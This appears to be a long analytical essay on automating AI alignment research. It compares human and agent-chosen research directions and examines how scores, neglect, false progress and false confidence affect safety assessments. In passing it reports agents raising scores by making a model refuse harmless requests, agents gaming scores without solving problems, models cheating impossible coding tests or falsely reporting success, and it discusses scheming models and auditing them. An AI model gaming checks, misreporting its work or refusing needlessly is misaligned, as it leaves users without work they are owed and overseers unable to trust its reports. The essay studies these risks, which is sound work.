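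The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 6.4 hours would cost about $130, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. The $4 excludes the cost of the chips used for training, so it can't be compared with the $22 per agent-hour in the first study.

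The contest was unfair to the human researchers because they never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it also benefited from luck. The geometric mean makes a single attempt especially risky, since one benchmark that fails to improve reduces the score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen which benchmark failed to improve might have fixed the method in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

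The human and agent ideas were sometimes very similar. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. They differed mainly in the details. In this case, the researcher had already found the direction, and the agents' advantage was that they could refine it.

### Human directions that made no difference

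The study's second use of the human ideas is a fairer test of who should choose a direction, because agents did all the experiments in both groups. In 30 runs, agents started from one researcher's idea. They had to implement it faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs on the same failures, agents chose their own starting point. The two groups reached similar scores.

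A smaller experiment on jailbreaks tested variety more directly. Seven teams were given no human ideas, seven were given one human idea that all five agents shared, and seven were given a different human idea for each agent. The teams with no human ideas scored slightly higher, but the differences were within the margins of error.

Chen and colleagues measured the variety of successive proposals, sorted into eight families of methods. At first, the search was wider with five different ideas (1.9 bits of entropy, equivalent to about 3.7 equally popular families) than with one shared idea (1.5 bits, or about 2.8 families). The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, or little more than one family.

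A varied start did not help in this experiment, but the agents soon converged, so the experiment can't show the effect of lasting variety. Wen and colleagues' agents, by contrast, stayed varied after receiving different suggestions.

The main runs have a similar limitation. Across the ten failures, variety stayed roughly level or fell slightly while the best score rose. Chen and colleagues conclude that broader exploration was not associated with better results. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a longer version of the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, adds that agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, before many of the searches had narrowed, and suggests that the varied early phase was the productive one.

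That is not necessarily so, because the best score so far rises fastest at the start. If the scores of 150 methods were drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, the best of the first 38 would average about 80% of the best of all 150. Luck alone could produce the early gains, so they are not evidence for or against variety.

Chen and colleagues also made two teams use less predictable methods by rejecting any proposal that another model rated too predictable. The new methods scored as well as the usual ones or better. On the independent audit, they were much safer than the usual ones for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. With one team for each failure, this shows only that the agents' usual choices are not always the best available.

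### Why the studies disagree

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the value of a direction.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model running the agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | One open problem | Ten well-studied failures |
| What people supplied | A vague suggestion, different for each agent | A complete written method |
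| Starting material | Code for the earlier methods | A survey of the literature |
| What agents shared | Findings and code | Findings, code and a ranked leaderboard |
| Comparison | One team against one | 30 runs against 30, and 21 teams on jailbreaks |
| Effect of human directions | Much higher score | No clear difference |

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Agents working on a well-studied failure can find a good method in the literature, so a researcher's idea adds little to what the agents have already read. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, which came from a well-known paper. Converging on one approach does little harm if it is close to the best one. In weak-to-strong training, the published methods scored poorly, so agents had more to gain by trying other approaches.

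The leaderboard probably also made agents converge, as visible scores did in the society of 936 agents. Chen and colleagues' agents began every round with a fresh conversation and read the rankings before proposing anything. But sharing may still have been worthwhile. Removing the shared forum and leaderboard from a team working on sycophancy lowered its score from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement. In teams without internet access, a literature survey raised the score from 20.7% to 29.4%.

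Each of those figures comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeating the same set-up changed the score by more than the gaps between these figures. If scores on Wen and colleagues' task vary as much between runs, part of the difference between their two teams could be luck.

The newer model may also need less help. *FML-bench* (2025), a test of agents on machine learning research, found that agents using the same language model tended to do better when they explored more widely. When one agent design ran on different models, how widely it explored did not determine the results on its own, because the models' reasoning and coding skills also mattered. A stronger model might therefore get better results from a narrow search, though neither Anthropic study compared two models on the same task.

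A better experiment would vary separately who supplies the directions and whether agents have to keep to different ones. With seven teams for each of the four combinations, it would need 28 teams and cost about $500,000 at Wen and colleagues' price of $18,000 per team. On Chen and colleagues' tasks, a team of five agents uses about $960 of model time in 48 hours, so 28 teams would cost about $27,000 plus the cost of chips. Many laboratories could afford this cheaper version, but it would test directions on tasks where they seem to matter least.

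### How the score sets the direction

People strongly influenced the agents by designing the score, even when they suggested no methods. Chen and colleagues tested this on *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page it is processing. They had a team of agents improve a model's score on just one benchmark. The team's best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where the model became worse than before training.

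They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, and each team worked on a different benchmark. In the three teams, the typical agent's best method achieved 69%, 24% and 79% of the possible improvement on its team's benchmark. On average, the three winning methods made almost no difference on tests their teams had not worked on.

Scoring the agents by the geometric mean of several benchmarks gave them a reason to look for more general methods. Suppose a method has shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05 on three benchmarks. Raising the last share to 0.10 increases the total score by 26%, as much as raising the second from 0.5 to a perfect 1. The agent will therefore probably work on its weakest benchmark without being told to. The methods developed with these combined scores did improve results on the hidden tests, so a broader score looks clearly better than a single benchmark.

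A broader score still leaves out some things that matter. The easiest way to make a model look safe is to have it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In one week-long run, twelve agents worked on ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version scored 48, but it failed the researchers' rules because it refused too often. The best version that passed scored only 22. Excessive refusals played a part in 69 of the 73 rejections. If the researchers had not thought to include a rule against them in advance, the agents' search would have favoured a much less useful model.

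The check on general ability was looser. The models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the check because its samples were small and it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. No single drop was large enough to rule out chance, but since all ten runs showed one, the agents' methods probably did some damage to general ability.

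Higher scores also stopped helping much at some point. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on the independent audit, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it only to 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method gained 6.2 points and the winner 6.6. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't say whether the gains stop. If they do, a laboratory would do better to move its agents to another failure or benchmark once they are halfway up the leaderboard. The agents had no reason to suggest switching because their score was still rising.

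### Choices that neither study tested

In both studies, people chose the problem and defined the score before the agents started. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong training because the problem is unusually well suited to automation, and Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure. The experiments therefore compare ways of choosing a method for a given problem. They do not test whether agents can decide which alignment problem deserves attention, divide compute between several problems, or notice a failure that has no benchmark.

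They also did not test how useful people are during a project. Researchers gave their directions at the start and could not change them after seeing results, which is when supervisors do much of their work. The experiments were also short and cheap, so a poor first choice did little damage.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to choosing a direction. They asked a research agent at Meta to create a benchmark for other agents, which meant deciding what to measure and how. The agent revised its benchmark over ten rounds, and AI judges checked whether the tasks were valid and useful. Claude Opus 5 then attempted the best version. A lower score meant the benchmark was harder and so more useful, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them.

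Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Opus 5 scored 98.0. For another benchmark, a person asked the agent in one sentence to test whether AI can tell if authors have answered a reviewer's criticism, and Opus 5 scored 83.1. When the agent was given detailed instructions on the same subject, it produced a benchmark on which Opus 5 scored 65.9. For a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, giving the agent detailed instructions lowered Opus 5's score from 90.7 to 84.4. In a third case, a person's advice halfway through the agent's work also made the benchmark harder.

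Li and colleagues conclude that people still play a pivotal role in this kind of work, particularly in coming up with ideas. The evidence is thin, since each benchmark had only ten tasks and the agent worked without direction in just one run, on a subject it chose itself. A person had also selected source material to go with the detailed instructions, and this may have helped as much as the instructions did. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' agents gained nothing from detailed ideas supplied by experienced people. The results may differ because those agents already had a score to work towards, while Li and colleagues' agent had to create one.

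## Whether automation will neglect the alignment problems that are hard to measure

A laboratory could set agents to work on every alignment problem that has a score and still not know whether its next model is safe, for three possible reasons. An important problem may get too little work (*neglect*). A proxy measure may improve while the thing it stands for does not (*false progress*). People may also misread the evidence as a whole, even if each piece of it is sound (*false confidence*).

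Suppose a company worries that its model lies about its goals. The company could neglect the question, assigning nobody to it because nobody can score the answer. It could make false progress if its agents raise the model's score on an honesty test by teaching the model to recognise the test. It could also gain false confidence by counting ten careful studies as ten separate reasons to release the model when all ten rely on the same mistaken method.

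### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. This research leads to an *overall safety assessment*, which is a judgement of how likely the new system is to be unsafe, based on all the evidence. If the assessment is favourable enough, the company releases the new system, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues focus on whether the new system is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, so their argument doesn't depend on sabotage.

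Research tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear criterion of success. Reasonable experts may disagree about the answer to a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, because it has no such criterion. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Most people couldn't write down a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but they recognise buses reliably, so a developer can train a model on their answers. The danger comes from hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which people make systematic errors. An agent trained on people's approval of such work will learn those errors.

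Alignment research has more tasks that are hard to measure than research on making models more capable. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark and adjust the training. Alignment researchers study proxies, such as honesty tests or weaker models trained to misbehave, because they can't give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. They then have to judge how well the results apply to the powerful model.

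In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues add that steering a body of research is also hard to supervise. Steering involves judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. If people do this badly, they will struggle to train agents to do it or to notice what the agents have neglected. The low agreement between safety researchers in Anthropic's *TASTE* study shows that judging proposals is fuzzy, but not the stronger claim that people err in the same direction.

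In the early stages of automation, people still set the targets and write the safety assessment. Later, agents propose the research directions and even the measures of success. People would then act much like a funding body, choosing between polished proposals that they have little time to read.

### Why errors can go unseen

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI agents' research to be harder to find than errors in human research. One reason is that training agents to win reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose 100 studies contain 20 errors that reviewers would catch and five that they would miss. If training removes the 20, the research improves, but reviewers find nothing wrong and may conclude that no errors remain.

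Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human reviewer might not think to check for this. Reviewers will have to work faster as agents produce more research, and they may eventually meet arguments that no person can follow.

Bowkis and colleagues cite some evidence from models released earlier in 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures come from tasks where models could not succeed honestly, so they don't measure how often ordinary research contains hidden errors. Bowkis and colleagues say that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

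Scientists usually correct their mistakes by continuing to test ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on this process, because a company might discover its mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

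The argument that automation will neglect hard-to-measure alignment problems applies to faults that first appear in a system powerful enough to hide them or to do permanent damage. It is too strong as a claim about all alignment research, because companies can learn from faults that are visible and reversible. OpenAI, for example, released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, then withdrew it.

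### Ten favourable papers

False confidence can arise even if every paper is correct. Suppose agents write ten papers on whether a new system is safe, and all ten are favourable. Each had a 90% chance of being favourable if the system is safe and a 30% chance if it is not. Before reading them, the laboratory thought the two possibilities equally likely. If the papers are independent:

risk = 0.3¹⁰ / (0.9¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰) ≈ 1 in 59,000

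Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, each paper has a 90% chance of being favourable whether or not the system is safe. The risk is then about 1 in 6.

An example with ten equally likely cases shows why. The assumption is true in eight of them, and the system is safe in four of those and unsafe in four. The assumption is false in the remaining two, one safe and one unsafe. Ten favourable papers practically rule out the four unsafe cases in which the assumption is true. That leaves six cases, and the system is unsafe in one of them.

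The assumption is false in two of those six cases, so the chance that it is false has risen from 20% to about 33%. Uniformly good results like these should make the laboratory more suspicious of its methods.

| Favourable papers | Risk if the papers are independent | Risk with the doubtful shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 32% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 17% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 17% |

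Agents can easily write another 90 papers of the same kind, but these would hardly change the risk. One favourable paper that does not rely on the assumption, with the same 90% and 30% chances, would lower the risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 16.

People who know that AI-written research is unreliable may give each paper less weight, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the laboratory assumes that each paper has a 60% chance of being favourable if the system is unsafe, instead of 30%. Ten favourable papers would still lower its estimate of the risk to about 1 in 59, and 20 would lower it to about 1 in 3,300. The laboratory has to discount the papers as a group. If it discounts them heavily enough, it avoids false confidence but gets little use from most of the research.

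The figures are invented, and real assumptions are rarely just true or false. Papers can also share unnoticed weaknesses because the same model wrote them or their reviewers have the same biases. Bowkis and colleagues point out that choosing a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but if an agent chooses them, the laboratory has to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

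### A decisive test that nobody can safely run

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) explains the difference between alignment and capabilities research as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. For example, testing a drug in a dish is safe but may not show what it does in a patient, while giving it to the patient is more informative but could be fatal.

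A company that wants an AI system to make money can train it in stages, first to increase the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, then a whole company. Although the later stages carry financial and legal risks, the company can survive several failures and learn from them. But nobody can test a method for aligning superintelligence by releasing a misaligned superintelligence and correcting it after the catastrophe. Griffin concludes that automated alignment research could fall behind capabilities research even if alignment is solvable.

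*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) describes how automating alignment research could end badly without any deception by the AI. A company asks an early, roughly human-level system to work out how to align a much stronger one. The system produces what Wentworth calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem. The alignment team can't test the answer safely, but accepts it and builds the stronger system. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal may not help, because an argument that sounds good to the researchers is easier to find than a real solution.

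The same AI would presumably produce slop in capabilities research too, but failed training runs or poor benchmark scores would expose much of it. Wentworth describes a scenario but does not measure how often plausible alignment research is wrong, which weakens the argument.

A reader of Griffin's note replied that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with small gaps between models. If each model differs only slightly from the last, what researchers learn from one should mostly apply to the next. This is a good reason to test alignment methods on every new model. But small risks can add up. If each new model has a 2% chance of defeating the current methods unnoticed, there is about a 33% chance that this happens within 20 models. Gradual progress helps most when a failure causes visible but limited harm before the next model arrives.

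### Empirical and conceptual research

Much alignment research gets useful feedback even when no single score measures its progress. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes three ways of evaluating research. In some work, researchers check whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was informative, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts. In conceptual research, they can't test the answer by experiment or mathematics, so they have to think and argue about it.

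Whether research counts as conceptual here depends on how people can check it, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Deciding which dangers a future AI system might pose does count, as does writing an overall safety case before anyone can test it.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research. People have a good record of judging experimental science, and experiments on AI models are faster than experiments on cells or brains. People have a weaker record of judging philosophy and forecasting, so conceptual work is more likely to be neglected if companies automate what they can evaluate. But a laboratory may be able to study a problem with experiments even if it can't score progress on it, so not every problem that lacks a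 score is at risk of neglect.

Carlsmith also notes that other industries need AI systems to do fuzzy work, such as planning a business or looking for new cancer treatments. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to get better at evaluating it. That should help alignment researchers, but it may come too late. A company might first automate capabilities research, where feedback is good, and learn how to evaluate fuzzy work only after building much more powerful systems.

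### Judging work and producing it

Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) argues that hiring experts to do work you couldn't do yourself goes wrong when you don't understand the problem. It uses a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client can't recognise that the request is impossible, and would also struggle to tell a good expert from a confident fraud.

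Better interfaces can prevent some mistakes. Wentworth retells a story in which pilots kept raising the landing gear by accident because its lever looked the same as the one beside it, until somebody put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. But the designer had to know which mistake to prevent. Wentworth therefore advises people who hope to delegate alignment to learn more about it themselves, and says even partial understanding helps.

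A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer argued that if this were generally false, even a person who had fully solved alignment could not convince anybody. The reviewer thinks delegation might work if people proceed slowly, examine each proposal at length and have strong protection against deception.

Checking an argument is plausibly easier than producing one, but that may not be enough. Suppose reviewers accept every correct argument and catch 90% of wrong ones. If 50 of 100 arguments are correct, they accept 55, of which five are wrong. If only five are correct, they accept about 14 or 15, and roughly two thirds of those are wrong. Correct answers are rare on the hardest problems, so reviewers need to catch a larger share of errors there, but they are probably less able to.

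Carlsmith suggests evaluating the process that produced an answer as well as the answer itself. For example, a laboratory could examine how an agent behaves on many tasks with known answers before trusting it on a task whose answer is unknown. This would give people evidence beyond the agent's argument, provided that the agent behaves similarly on both kinds of task.

### Handing scored problems to agents

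The most direct reply to the worry about neglect is that if agents take over well-specified problems, people will have more time for the hard-to-measure ones, which could then get more attention than they do now. Wen and colleagues observe that the time researchers spend on well-specified problems is taken from vaguer, riskier projects that need human judgement more.

Whether this happens depends on how much checking the agents' work needs. Suppose six people work on scored problems and produce six results a week, each of which takes two hours to check. If agents replace them and produce 60 results a week, checking takes 120 hours, or three full-time people, and the other three are free. If the agents produce 120, checking takes all six people. A laboratory that wants to free its researchers may therefore have to limit how much its agents produce.

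A computer can do some of this checking, but probably not all. The agents in Anthropic's first study found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and Anthropic concluded that people need to inspect both the results and the methods. Wen and colleagues expect that designing good tests will become the main limit on alignment research. This work takes skilled people, who might otherwise work on the vaguer projects.

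Compute is a separate question, because a laboratory may have good reason to put more of it into scored problems once agents get better at them. Suppose a scored direction and an unscored one are equally valuable, and the laboratory has 100 units of compute. Under the earlier formula with logarithmic returns and k = 10 for both, the best split is 50 to 50. If agents make each unit ten times as productive on the scored direction, the best split shifts only to about 55 to 45 in its favour, because returns there fall off sooner.

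If returns diminish more slowly, so that value grows with the square root of productive compute, the same tenfold improvement means the best split becomes 91 to 9 in favour of scored problems. A shift towards scored problems therefore doesn't prove neglect. That shift is much harder to justify if the laboratory needs both kinds of work to decide whether a model is safe, since more jailbreak tests can't replace an explanation of what those tests show.

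AI companies publish little about how they divide their resources, so the claim that automation will neglect hard-to-measure alignment problems is still a prediction based on incentives. It is supported by evidence that people and organisations shift their effort towards what they can measure.

### From scored problems to unscored ones

Progress on one scored problem might also help with unscored ones. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training partly for this reason. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train AI systems to make fuzzier judgments, such as whether a research project has a sensible scope.

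It is hard to know whether such training has worked. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a laboratory wants an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The laboratory might train the agent on the easier task of predicting the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn to predict their results perfectly and still design poor experiments. The laboratory can't measure how well the skill carried over unless it can already judge the experiments.

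Researchers can get indirect evidence about how a model will do on problems they can't check by raising the difficulty in small steps. Carlsmith suggests training a model on the easiest problems and testing it on the next level, where people can still check the answers. If it does well, there is some reason to expect it to do well one level higher, where they can't. This evidence is useful but weaker than a direct test. One method from Anthropic's first study worked on mathematics but made coding worse, so a method's results can differ even between two subjects where people can check the answers.

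Another approach is *scalable oversight*, which uses AI to help people evaluate work they could not judge alone. Two AI systems might argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, or an AI might break a large question into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements. Existing methods also lack a way to combine the answers when their errors are related. In the example of the ten papers, the laboratory could hold a debate about each paper, correctly find no fault in any of them, and still underestimate the risk.

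Researchers can test these methods on problems where somebody knows the answer. Carlsmith proposes keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people can find them with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking agents to continue completed research projects that the models have not seen, or to forecast sets of related events.

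These proposals would let people score parts of research judgement, which would reduce the number of neglected problems. They are the best answer to the claim that judgement can't be measured at all. Their weakness is that an expert already knows the answer in each test. A method that helps a non-specialist catch up with an expert may not help the expert on a problem that nobody has solved.

### Auditing as a science of rising numbers

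*Alignment auditing* means investigating an AI system for worrying behaviour or goals. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposes a common measure of progress for this field. Researchers would build tools for agents that perform audits, and measure how much the tools help the agents find known faults in a standard set of test models.

A researcher with a tool for comparing two versions of a model might now try it on a few models and see whether the results look sensible. Under the proposal, they would give the tool to an auditing agent and measure whether the agent more often discovers, for instance, that training on insecure code has made a model misbehave more widely. Marks expects such a measure to help new researchers find useful work, show which approaches deserve more investment and make the field less dependent on a few leading figures.

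Richard Ngo replied that great science comes from new concepts, which researchers often can't compare numerically with old ones. For example, nobody could have listed in advance the problems that Darwin's theory would solve. In Ngo's view, a bad measure is worse than none, and junior researchers should try to understand misalignment instead of improving somebody else's proxy. Marks agreed that bad measures can be worse than none but defended this one, arguing that solving a problem nobody else can solve is good evidence of a real insight, as when physicists built the atomic bomb.

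Ngo's argument is a strong reason not to guide all alignment research by one metric. It is less persuasive against a metric for auditing tools, because a researcher with a new theory can still use the metric to show what the theory makes possible. Such a metric also has an advantage over an ordinary honesty benchmark, because researchers put the fault into the test model and so know whether the agent has found it.

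Other objections concern the test models. Ryan Greenblatt worried that these models may differ greatly from the misaligned systems that matter most, since current models are bad at concealing their aims. Tools that do well on the test models could then give a false impression of progress. Fabien Roger thought most of the difficulty and value lies in building good test models. Roger expected a technique to work either almost always or almost never on a given model, so a rise in an agent's success from 50% to 60% would mean little.

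Marks accepted much of this. When he made the proposal, the field had only one high-quality environment for open-ended audits, and it had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build. He estimated that another would take 1.5 to 3 months. He also wanted tests on faults that arose naturally, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, because relying on methods that work only on artificial faults would be dangerous.

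Nobody knows how many natural faults there are to find. A laboratory could estimate the number with a method that ecologists use to count fish. If one auditor finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and ten appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two auditors have found 25, so about five remain. But this works only if the auditors search independently. If they are copies of one model, all 15 faults on the shorter list might also appear on the longer one. The estimate would then be 20, and the audit would look complete even if both copies had missed the same ten faults.

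A shared measure would therefore be useful for comparing auditing tools, but a high score should not by itself count as evidence that a new model is safe. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that their own benchmarks are proxies for how models behave in real use, and that researchers have to revise them as models become more capable. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

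### Safeguards for unscored work

A safeguard against neglect may do nothing to prevent false progress or false confidence. For example, more funding for unscored research doesn't make a bad honesty test more accurate. Even with a better test, researchers would still need to work out how to combine ten related papers.

| Safeguard | What it mainly addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute reserved for unscored work | Neglect | Teams can relabel scored projects to qualify |
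| Researchers' time reserved for unscored work | Neglect | Checking the agents' output can use it up |
| Tests that the agents never see | False progress | The tests wear out if people keep choosing methods by them |
| Human inspection of methods | False progress | People may miss errors unlike their own |
| Varied assumptions, models and methods | False confidence | Some shared weaknesses are unknown |
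| Planted errors | False confidence | Real errors may be harder to find |

A promise to reserve compute doesn't guarantee that researchers will get it, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found. Much conceptual work needs little compute but a lot of expert attention. A laboratory should therefore reserve people's hours as well, and somebody who is not judged on benchmark results should decide how to use them. The laboratory could publish the amount of compute and hours reserved each year, so that outsiders could see whether either had shrunk.

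To limit false progress, a laboratory should hide some tests from both the agents and the people who select their methods. But hidden tests can't reveal a fault that none of them covers, so people still need to read some of the agents' work without knowing its score.

Varying the assumptions behind the evidence can greatly reduce false confidence. Suppose the laboratory had divided the ten papers evenly between two assumptions, each with an independent 20% chance of being false. Ten favourable results would then leave a risk of about 1 in 25 instead of 1 in 6. With five such assumptions and two papers on each, the risk would be about 1 in 500. Using several AI models helps only if their mistakes differ, and models from different companies may still have learned from the same papers.

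The laboratory can also test the shared assumption directly. If a test reduces the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 5%, the risk after ten favourable papers falls to about 1 in 21. Each paper should therefore list the assumptions that would overturn its conclusion if false, so that the people writing the safety assessment can see which ones recur.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the review process by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. If the reviewers find 30 of 40 planted errors, the laboratory knows they can miss at least a quarter. It should assume they miss a larger share of the errors that agents make unintentionally, since nobody knows what those look like.

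They also propose having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. This would save reviewers time, and researchers could score the new studies by how well another agent can use them to predict the original findings. But if the original research relies on a false assumption, the new studies might share it and score well because of it.

All these safeguards take time, especially people's time, and a company competing to release its next model may not want to wait. Carlsmith lists a shortage of time, staff and compute among the main ways automated alignment research could fail. A company can reduce the pressure to accept weak evidence by deciding before the research starts what level of risk would delay a release. If its limit is 1 in 1,000 and its evidence leaves a risk of 1 in 6, it should delay the release and test the shared assumption,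 because another 90 papers that rely on that assumption will not lower the risk.
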